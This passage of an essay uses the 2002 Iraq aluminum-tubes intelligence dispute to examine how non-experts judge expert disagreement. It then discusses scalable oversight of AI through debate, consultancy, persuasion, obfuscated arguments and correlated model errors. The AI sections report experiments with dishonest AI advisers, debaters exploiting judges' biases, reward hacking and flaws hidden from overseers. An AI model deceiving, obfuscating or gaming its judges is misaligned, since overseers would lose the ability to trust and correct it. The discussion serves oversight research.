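If B repeats whatever A says, both probabilities are 1, so the odds don't change. They also don't change if B follows A only 80 percent of the time, or 40 percent, as long as B is equally likely to follow A whether A is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a follower a "non-discriminating reflector". B's agreement adds support only if B is more likely to agree with A when A is right than when A is wrong.

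The numbers in this example are illustrative. An official starts at even odds on what the tubes are for, and any agency that judges for itself is right 70 percent of the time, whatever their true use.

| Who says the tubes are for centrifuges | Odds for centrifuges | Chance of centrifuges |
|---|---|---|
| One agency | 2.3 to 1 | 70% |
| Five agencies that judged independently | 69 to 1 | 99% |
| One agency and four that copied it | 2.3 to 1 | 70% |
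| One agency and four that checked its work, each agreeing 90% of the time if it is right and 60% if it is wrong | 12 to 1 | 92% |
| One agency and four that copied it, while two others independently say rockets | 0.4 to 1 | 30% |

In the last row the agencies vote five to two for centrifuges, and the official should still think rockets more likely.

The real agencies fell between copying one another and judging independently. DIA had its own analysts, but NSA and NGA had no known means of checking the engineering. Albright also says that senior officials had apparently stated their opinions before the final vote, and he asks whether some agencies voted with the administration. If they did, agencies that never consulted one another could still have all copied the administration's view.

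A novice often cannot tell whether experts' opinions are independent. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that the novice may then assume they are until he learns otherwise. Goldman disagreed, because people in the same field so often take their views from the same third party. His caution applies to intelligence agencies, which share reports and had all learned after the 1991 Gulf War that they had underestimated Iraq's nuclear program.

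DOE's side needs the same scrutiny. INR took its engineering from DOE, so the two dissents contained only one engineering opinion. The IAEA provided a better second opinion. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Evidence on Iraq's Aluminum Tubes Misrepresented* says the centrifuge experts who advised the IAEA independently supported DOE's criticisms. The two groups had some contact, since a DOE expert attended the Vienna meeting in 2001, but the IAEA's engineers had their own experience of running centrifuges.

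In *When experts disagree*, David Coady accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea, but he argues that dependent opinions can add something. INR may be an example, because it did no engineering but had to decide which engineers to follow. If an agency backs the better specialists 60 percent of the time, its choice multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, compared with 2.3 for an independent judgment.

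NSA and NGA may have chosen the CIA as thoughtfully as INR chose DOE. An official could have asked NSA and NGA why they trusted the CIA's engineers over DOE's. INR's reason for choosing DOE was that the technical experts worked there.

Newspaper readers could not question the experts themselves. Simon Henderson, a commentator who defended the centrifuge theory in 2002, noted that an expert in Washington had called the tubes "a weak indicator". But the New York Times had reported that the tubes' specifications persuaded American intelligence experts, and Henderson concluded that the tubes seemed a strong indicator. He had some technical arguments of his own, but a reader without any would naturally have sided with the larger and more official group. The sentence in the Times did not show how many of the intelligence experts had done the calculations.

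### Can a novice use the cues at all?

Levy thinks Goldman's cues don't let novices choose reliably between experts. He grants that people use the cues and that they are the right things to look for, but he argues that a novice needs expertise to use them well. For example, scientists depend on one another constantly, and the healthy amount of dependence differs from field to field, so an outsider cannot easily tell sensible deference from herd behavior.

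Levy compares the novice to an "epistemic trespasser", an expert who passes judgment on someone else's field. For example, a specialist in the evolution of viruses is usually not competent to decide whether a lockdown does more good than harm. Levy argues that if experts are unreliable outside their own fields, novices must be at least as unreliable when they judge a dispute between experts.

In his view, people use the cues to extend trust they already have. Much of what happened with the tubes fits that description. Readers who trusted the CIA accepted its claim that NGIC was the national authority on rockets, while INR's analysts trusted DOE's engineers. Both groups deferred to credentials, but only INR's analysts got the right answer.

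Levy is less convincing about independence, at least in this case. An outsider would struggle to decide whether thousands of climate scientists have influenced one another too much. But only about ten agencies voted on the tubes, and an official without an engineering degree could have asked each of them who had done its calculations, and understood if the answer was "nobody".

Levy also argues that if a cue could settle a lasting dispute, people would already have used it. That assumes they have had the chance to use it. DOE had published the match between the tubes and Iraq's rocket on a secret website that most members of Congress could not have searched.

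He would rather give up on the novice's problem and improve the way people place their trust. For a government, that might mean sending such disputes to a standing panel like JAEIC well before a crisis. This would not have helped a senator in October 2002, who had to vote on war within days.

### Deferring to the narrowest specialty

INR deferred to the people who knew most about the machine in question. Brookings credits its analysts with "the good sense to defer to the DOE". As a general rule, this would mean finding the narrowest specialty that covers the question and believing the people in it. The result depends on how the official describes the question:

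| Subject | Who knew it | What they thought of the tubes |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq's weapons programs | CIA and DIA, among others | Probably for centrifuges |
| Rockets | NGIC | Poor rocket bodies |
| Iraq's 81 mm rocket | DOE's analysts and IAEA inspectors | The same dimensions |
| Centrifuges | DOE's laboratories, Joe and the CIA's outside panel | Mostly poor rotors |
| Centrifuges with aluminum rotors | IAEA advisers who had run them | Poor rotors |

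The narrower descriptions give better answers here, but an official could have stopped at "rockets" and believed NGIC. A CIA officer could also have argued that the dispute was about Iraq's intentions, so the relevant specialists were those who studied Iraq. To choose sensibly, the official would have had to ask which facts the answer depended on and who had them. Whether the tubes suited an Iraqi rocket depended on the rocket's measurements, which NGIC did not have.

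Even the right specialists can go wrong if they see only part of the evidence, as the CIA's outside panel did. An official who followed the rule but heard only from that panel would have reached the wrong answer.

The rule can also fail when the specialists have seen all the evidence. Imagine that in 1989 a customs officer finds parts for large electromagnets on their way to Iraq. He asks an engineer who builds modern centrifuges whether the parts could be for enriching uranium. The engineer says nobody has made a serious effort to enrich uranium with magnets for decades, and the parts are probably for ordinary industry. A historian of the first atomic bomb, who could not design a magnet, remembers that the Americans once used this method and suspects that Iraq is copying them.

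The shipment is invented, but Iraq did revive the method, so the historian would have been right. The engineer knows more about enrichment, but he judges the parts by what a competent modern program would buy. WINPAC said DOE was misjudging the tubes in the same way, and the rule does not protect against this mistake when an expert really makes it.

### Finding something to check

Goldman calls a statement esoteric if only specialists can tell whether it is true, and exoteric if outsiders can. A novice can look for an exoteric question that bears on the esoteric dispute. For the tubes, the best such question was whether their dimensions matched those of a rocket Iraq already made.

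DOE's specialists raised another question that officials could judge without technical knowledge. In April 2001, they asked why Iraq was haggling over prices with suppliers around the world if the tubes were for a secret bomb project.

But some of the easiest facts to check, such as Iraq's breach of UN sanctions, fitted both explanations equally well. Before checking a fact, the official should therefore ask what each side would expect him to find. If both would expect the same thing, checking it won't help him tell who is right.

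A well-chosen check can still give the wrong result. Suppose that Iraq needs rockets but also wants a bomb. It orders 60,000 tubes in the rocket's exact dimensions and secretly sets aside 12,500 of them, about a fifth, to make the 25,000 rotors in the NIE's estimate. The official finds that the tubes' dimensions match the rocket's, and inspectors find the rocket factory full of tubes. Both findings are correct, but the official concludes that the tubes are for rockets and misses the nuclear program.

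He mistook an answer about the order for an answer about every tube in it. Levy's warning about trespassing applies here. Anyone can compare the measurements, but judging how much they prove may require considerable expertise. The official should have taken the match back to the specialists and asked what else could explain it.

### Choosing the rules without the answer

Both rules can give the right answer about the tubes, but that would mean little if someone had chosen them for that reason. People were already using both before the war. INR followed the first rule when it deferred to DOE's engineers in its dissent of October 2002. By early September, a CIA officer had followed the second when he suggested getting the Italian rocket's specifications to test his own agency's theory.

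Other people had reasons for using different rules. Trusting the majority usually makes sense, and so does trusting the official authority on rockets. After 1991 it was also reasonable to worry more about underestimating Iraq than overestimating it. An official in September 2002 did not know which of these rules would lead him to the wrong answer, but he could have known that a majority's opinion counts for less when many of its members have not examined the evidence, whoever turns out to be right.

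The NIE's other nuclear claims offer a modest test. An official who trusted DOE on everything nuclear would have been right about the tubes but wrong about the program as a whole. Deferring to the laboratories only on rotors would have avoided that mistake, but it would have left him with no specialists to follow on the larger question.

A simple check against a calendar would have raised suspicion about the claim that Iraq was buying uranium from Niger. One of the documents behind the claim mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", but that date was a Friday. The American embassy in Rome received the papers in October 2002, but the CIA's analysts did not obtain copies until months later. When the IAEA's staff saw them, they recognized the forgery immediately.

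Two successes on claims about the same country in the same year are a weak test. The less alarmed experts were right both times, so an official who always believed the less alarmed side would have done just as well on the tubes and the uranium, and better than DOE on the program as a whole. But that official would have been badly wrong about Iraq in 1990.

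## What the case suggests about judging AI systems that know more than their overseers

Officials who had to judge the tubes could question people on both sides, but someone who supervises an AI system may have to accept or reject its conclusion with nobody else to ask. The problem begins during training. Developers commonly have people rate a model's answers, then adjust the model to earn higher ratings. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues pointed out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) that if the raters can't tell true answers from false ones, the model may learn only to sound truthful. Researchers call the task of supervising systems that know more than their supervisors "scalable oversight".

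The tubes case is a useful precedent because officials chose wrongly even though experts within the government had the right answer. Much of the failure came from what officials were shown, such as a table that left out the Iraqi rocket. An overseer who sees only what an AI system reports could miss a decisive fact in the same way, without any sign that something is missing.

The case could also mislead, because the gap in knowledge between the experts and the officials was small. An official could have closed much of it by comparing a few measurements. The experts were human and had trained in different places, and others could repeat their tests or go to Iraq and look. Someone who learns from this case to look for one simple, decisive fact may be badly prepared for an AI system whose reasoning no person can follow.

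### Debate and consultancy

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed having two AI systems argue against each other before a human judge who knows less than either. Training rewards each system for winning. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and his colleagues said experiments would have to test this claim in each setting.

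In consultancy, a single system advises the judge, who can question it. Michael and colleagues introduced this arrangement to compare it with debate. They told the adviser which answer to defend, and half the time it was the wrong one. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge.

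A CIA briefing at the White House resembled consultancy, and the Senate briefings at which the CIA and DOE both spoke resembled debate. But the CIA's analysts believed their answer, while an adviser in these experiments may knowingly defend a false one. A judge can sometimes catch a liar in a contradiction, but questioning Joe in July 2001 could not have revealed the history of Iraq's rocket tubes, because he didn't know it.

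Debate can reduce a question that the judge cannot answer to one that he can. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with prime numbers. Suppose Alice says how many primes there are among the first 1,048,576 whole numbers, and Bob says she is wrong. The judge cannot repeat the count, but he can referee:

1. Alice gives a separate count for each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two add up to her total.
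2. If her total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong too. Bob says which.
3. They divide that half in the same way and continue until one number is left.
4. The judge checks whether that number is prime.

This takes 20 halvings, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. The judge does some addition and checks one number instead of more than a million. DOE's specialists could have similarly narrowed the tubes dispute from Iraq's intentions to the wall thickness of an Iraqi rocket, which anyone with a tube and a gauge could measure.

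### What happened when non-experts judged

Irving and colleagues first tried debate with a machine as the judge. They trained a program to recognize handwritten digits from only six pixels, and it was right 59.4 percent of the time when the pixels were random. Then two debaters who could see the whole image, one honest and one lying, took turns choosing the pixels. When the liar had to name a false digit at the start, the program sided with the honest debater 88.9 percent of the time. When the liar could switch digits, that fell to 74.4 percent. The CIA's analysts had similar freedom to change their claim. They first matched the tubes to one centrifuge, then to parts of two.

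Michael and colleagues used human judges and, in their main test, human debaters, most from a university debating team. The debaters argued about science fiction stories that the judge had not read. They could show the judge short passages, and software marked exact quotations so the judge knew they were genuine. Judges chose the right answer 84 percent of the time after a debate and 74 percent after a consultancy. In about half the wrong verdicts after consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest adviser. The missing rocket is a close parallel, though the CIA's analysts may have left it out for reasons other than dishonesty.

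Debate gave no advantage when GPT-4 argued, partly because GPT-4 was bad at defending false answers. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used a stronger model and selected its most persuasive arguments. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time with debate, 78 percent with a single adviser and 60 percent with no help. Letting the judges ask questions during the debate did not change their accuracy. If that also holds for senators, they gained more from hearing the CIA and DOE answer each other than from asking their own questions.

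Officials in 2002 already expected Iraq to restart its nuclear program, whereas people judging a dispute about an unfamiliar story have no strong opinion to overcome. Two later experiments are closer to the officials' situation. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people with either mainstream or skeptical views about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy from 63 to 70 percent, while a single adviser left it almost unchanged. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technical subjects, about half of whom started with a false general belief. Debate raised accuracy from 41 to 58 percent, while a single adviser did not improve it.

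| Experiment | Who argued | Evidence the judge saw | Right after debate | Right after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | Verified quotations | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | Verified quotations | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Verified quotations | 88% | 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | Arguments citing sources | 70% | 60% |
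| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | Arguments | 58% | 49% |

Debate beat consultancy by about ten points in four of the five rows. But judges did much worse in the last two rows, where they had no verified quotations. The questions and the judges' starting beliefs also differed, so the table can't show how much the quotations mattered. Khan and colleagues thought they mattered a great deal, because without them a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story. An accuracy of 58 percent is not far above chance, and would give a senator little reason for confidence when voting on a war.

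Carro and colleagues also combined the judges' verdicts by majority vote, which was right 43 percent of the time before the debate and 62.5 percent after it. In a separate test, judges who discussed the question after watching a debate did no better than before the discussion. This suggests that a panel should hear both sides and then vote independently. The agencies that voted on the tubes had not all heard DOE's case.

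Companies may prefer AI judges because human time is expensive, but the results for them are mixed. In the same study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. Another approach has two AI advisers work through their disagreement step by step. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), this improved on debate by about 6 percentage points for the weakest AI judges but did slightly worse than debate for stronger ones.

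Researchers have also begun to train models through debate. Carro and colleagues cite *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) as the first evidence that this training makes models less likely to earn rewards by cheating. They also cite a study in which debaters learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

### How good would a single adviser have to be?

The experiments may make consultancy look worse than it would be in practice, because the adviser in them is wrong half the time and a real adviser might be right much more often. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that researchers have criticized consultancy as a standard of comparison.

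The results from Rahman and colleagues make it possible to estimate how much this matters. Taking all their consultancies together, judges were right 84 percent of the time when the adviser argued for the truth and 37 percent when he argued for a falsehood. If the adviser is right with probability *q*, and judges respond to him as they did in the experiment, their accuracy is

0.84 × *q* + 0.37 × (1 − *q*)

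| How often the adviser is right | Judge questions him and decides | Judge accepts whatever he says |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 61% | 50% |
| 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 90% | 79% | 90% |

In the same study, judges who heard a debate were right 70 percent of the time, so a single adviser who is right more than about 70 percent of the time would serve them better. If the adviser is right 90 percent of the time, the judges would do best to accept the adviser's answers without evaluating them.

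This is a serious argument for trusting a generally reliable adviser, and officials could have used it to justify relying on the CIA, but it concerns average accuracy over many questions. An adviser who is right nine times in ten may still be wrong about the question that leads to a war, and a judge who always accepts the adviser's answer will not catch that mistake. In 2002, DOE's disagreement gave officials a reason to treat the tubes as an exception and hear both sides, a warning that a person who consults only one AI system does not get.

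### Arguments that win for other reasons

AI systems can now persuade people better than most human experts can. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt, 2026) reports on 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the human persuaders, who included professional canvassers and world championship debaters, even when the humans had time to prepare and could win £1,000 bonuses.

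The AI systems' advantage seemed to come from producing large amounts of information quickly. After coaching, human experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and length. An AI system could write in minutes as many reports on the tubes as the CIA wrote in a year and a half. The debate experiments may have removed part of this advantage by limiting the length of arguments. In the study by Carro and colleagues, each debater had at most 100 words a turn.

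A persuasive argument can be true or misleading, and people who know little about the subject are most at risk of being misled. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that when people had little confidence in their first answers, AI systems persuaded them of falsehoods about as well as of truths. Falsehoods were relatively less persuasive to people who were already confident of the truth. Arguing for the truth also gave AI persuaders less of an advantage than it gave human ones.

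A second debater can expose a false argument, but the judge may still be swayed by the argument's style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that rhetorical tricks such as jargon and padding moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward whichever side used them.

Persuasive skill can also help the judge. Khan and colleagues found that AI judges became more accurate when both sides in a debate were made more persuasive, although making a single adviser more persuasive had the opposite effect. In the debates, the side with the right answer gained more from the extra skill. The experiment used stories with verified quotations, so the result may not hold where a judge has nothing to check.

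### A flaw that neither side can find

In the prime-number example, Bob always knows which half to attack, but sometimes a debater in his position would not. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes a debater who breaks a problem into many smaller claims so that both sides know there is a mistake somewhere but neither can find it. Finding it might require factoring a huge number, which no known method can do in a reasonable time.

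Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one of them is false. If the opponent can point to it, the judge only has to check that step. If neither side can find it, and the judge has time to check 20 steps at random, he has a 2 percent chance of finding it. He will probably see 20 correct steps while the opponent can say only that something is wrong, so he can't easily tell an honest opponent from one who objects just to avoid losing.

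The paper's proposed remedy is to have the opponent estimate how likely each smaller claim is to be true, so that he does not have to find the false one. The remedy's guarantees are mathematical, and a human judge might still struggle to use the estimates.

Even when an opponent can find the flaw, the judge may not understand it. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof that runs thousands of pages and uses mathematics the judge has never seen. The debaters would have to narrow their disagreement to a single inference simple enough for the judge to check, and even that might use concepts the judge does not know.

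The tubes dispute was easier to judge than the work of an AI system that knows more than its overseers, because DOE's specialists could name the CIA's mistakes, such as the forgotten end caps. The disputed spin tests came closest to having a flaw that nobody could locate, but the agencies could have rerun them.

### Copies of one model

The CIA and DOE had employed different people for decades and held different files. This is why DOE knew the dimensions of Iraq's rocket when NGIC and many CIA analysts did not. In many debate experiments, both debaters are copies of one model. Copies are equally skilled, so neither wins merely by being the better debater, but they also know the same things. If the model had never learned of Iraq's rocket, both copies might argue about Zippe's centrifuge, and the judge would never hear the fact that mattered most.

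Using several different models helps less than one might expect. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, from three different companies, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. For human forecasters, the correlation is typically 0.1 to 0.3. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 on one test for juries made of copies of a single model, Alibaba's Qwen3.

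A standard formula shows what such correlations do to a group. If *n* advisers' errors have an average correlation of *r*, averaging their answers reduces error by as much as averaging this number of independent advisers would:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

| Three advisers | Correlation of their errors | Equivalent number of independent advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Human forecasters | 0.1–0.3 | 1.9–2.5 |
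| GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| Copies of Qwen3 | 0.94–0.97 | 1.0 |

The comparison is rough because the correlations come from different tasks. Still, three copies of one model provide hardly more evidence than one copy, and models from three different companies provide only a little more.

The problem may grow as models improve. Both *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models tend to make more similar mistakes. Mixing models is still worthwhile. Carro and colleagues had panels of seven AI judges discuss a question and looked at the judges who began in the minority. When all seven were copies of one model, those with the right answer gave it up about twice as often as those with the wrong answer corrected it. In panels of different models, the reverse was true.

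### What an overseer can still check

The tubes were physical objects, so experts who disagreed about what they were for could still agree on how thick their walls were. Irving and colleagues note that debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if the coin always stays hidden. Some AI claims are as easy to check as the tubes' dimensions. An overseer can run a program that a model wrote, or look up a passage that it quoted. But the overseer has nothing comparable to measure when a model predicts that a policy will work over the next thirty years.

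The Iraq Survey Group reported its findings two years after the NIE, too late to prevent the war, but the findings showed which experts had been right. Overseers can measure an AI system's accuracy only on questions that somebody eventually settles, and a good record on those may be a poor guide to its accuracy on the rest. The experiments with judges have the same limitation, because researchers could score the verdicts only by choosing questions with known answers.

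Experts at DOE and the IAEA could also check the CIA experts' work. If an AI system surpasses every human specialist in a field, its overseers may have to rely on other AI systems that make similar mistakes. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a study of four simulated oversight games in which debate worked best, but every method tested did worse as the supervised system grew stronger.

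### Proofs with and without a machine check

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. They cover 372 groups of related results, which came from about 4,000 problems OpenAI had given the model. Most people cannot judge any of the manuscripts, and mathematicians can judge only those near their own fields. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), about an earlier set of attempts, OpenAI wrote that the correctness of such work is "hard to establish without expert review".

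Some of the new proofs come with versions in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* puts the share of main results with a Lean version at about 42 percent. In August, by contrast, OpenAI had released ten results that all had complete Lean proofs, according to Quartz (2026). The October collection therefore contains claims from one source that outsiders can check to very different degrees:

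| Claim | Who can check it |
|---|---|
| The Lean proof has no logical gap | Anyone who can run the software |
| The Lean statement means what the manuscript claims | Someone who knows both Lean and the subject |
| A proof without a Lean version is correct | A specialist with enough time |
| The result is new and important | Specialists in the field |

A Lean check is even better than measuring a tube, because a computer can check a long proof without being affected by fatigue or the proof's style. It also catches some of the hidden flaws that worry debate researchers, since Lean rejects false steps. But Lean would accept a correct proof of the wrong statement, just as an official could measure the tubes accurately and then compare them with the wrong rocket.

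More than half of the main results have no Lean version, so readers must trust the model or wait for specialists. Waiting has already proved useful, since Techno-Science reports that on 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after the discovery of a sign error, and revised fourteen others. The company had said some of the unformalized results could contain problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

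OpenAI had also consulted an independent group of mathematicians about how to publish the work. Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) explains that this consultation was not an endorsement. The group had asked AI companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on private models that other scientists cannot use.
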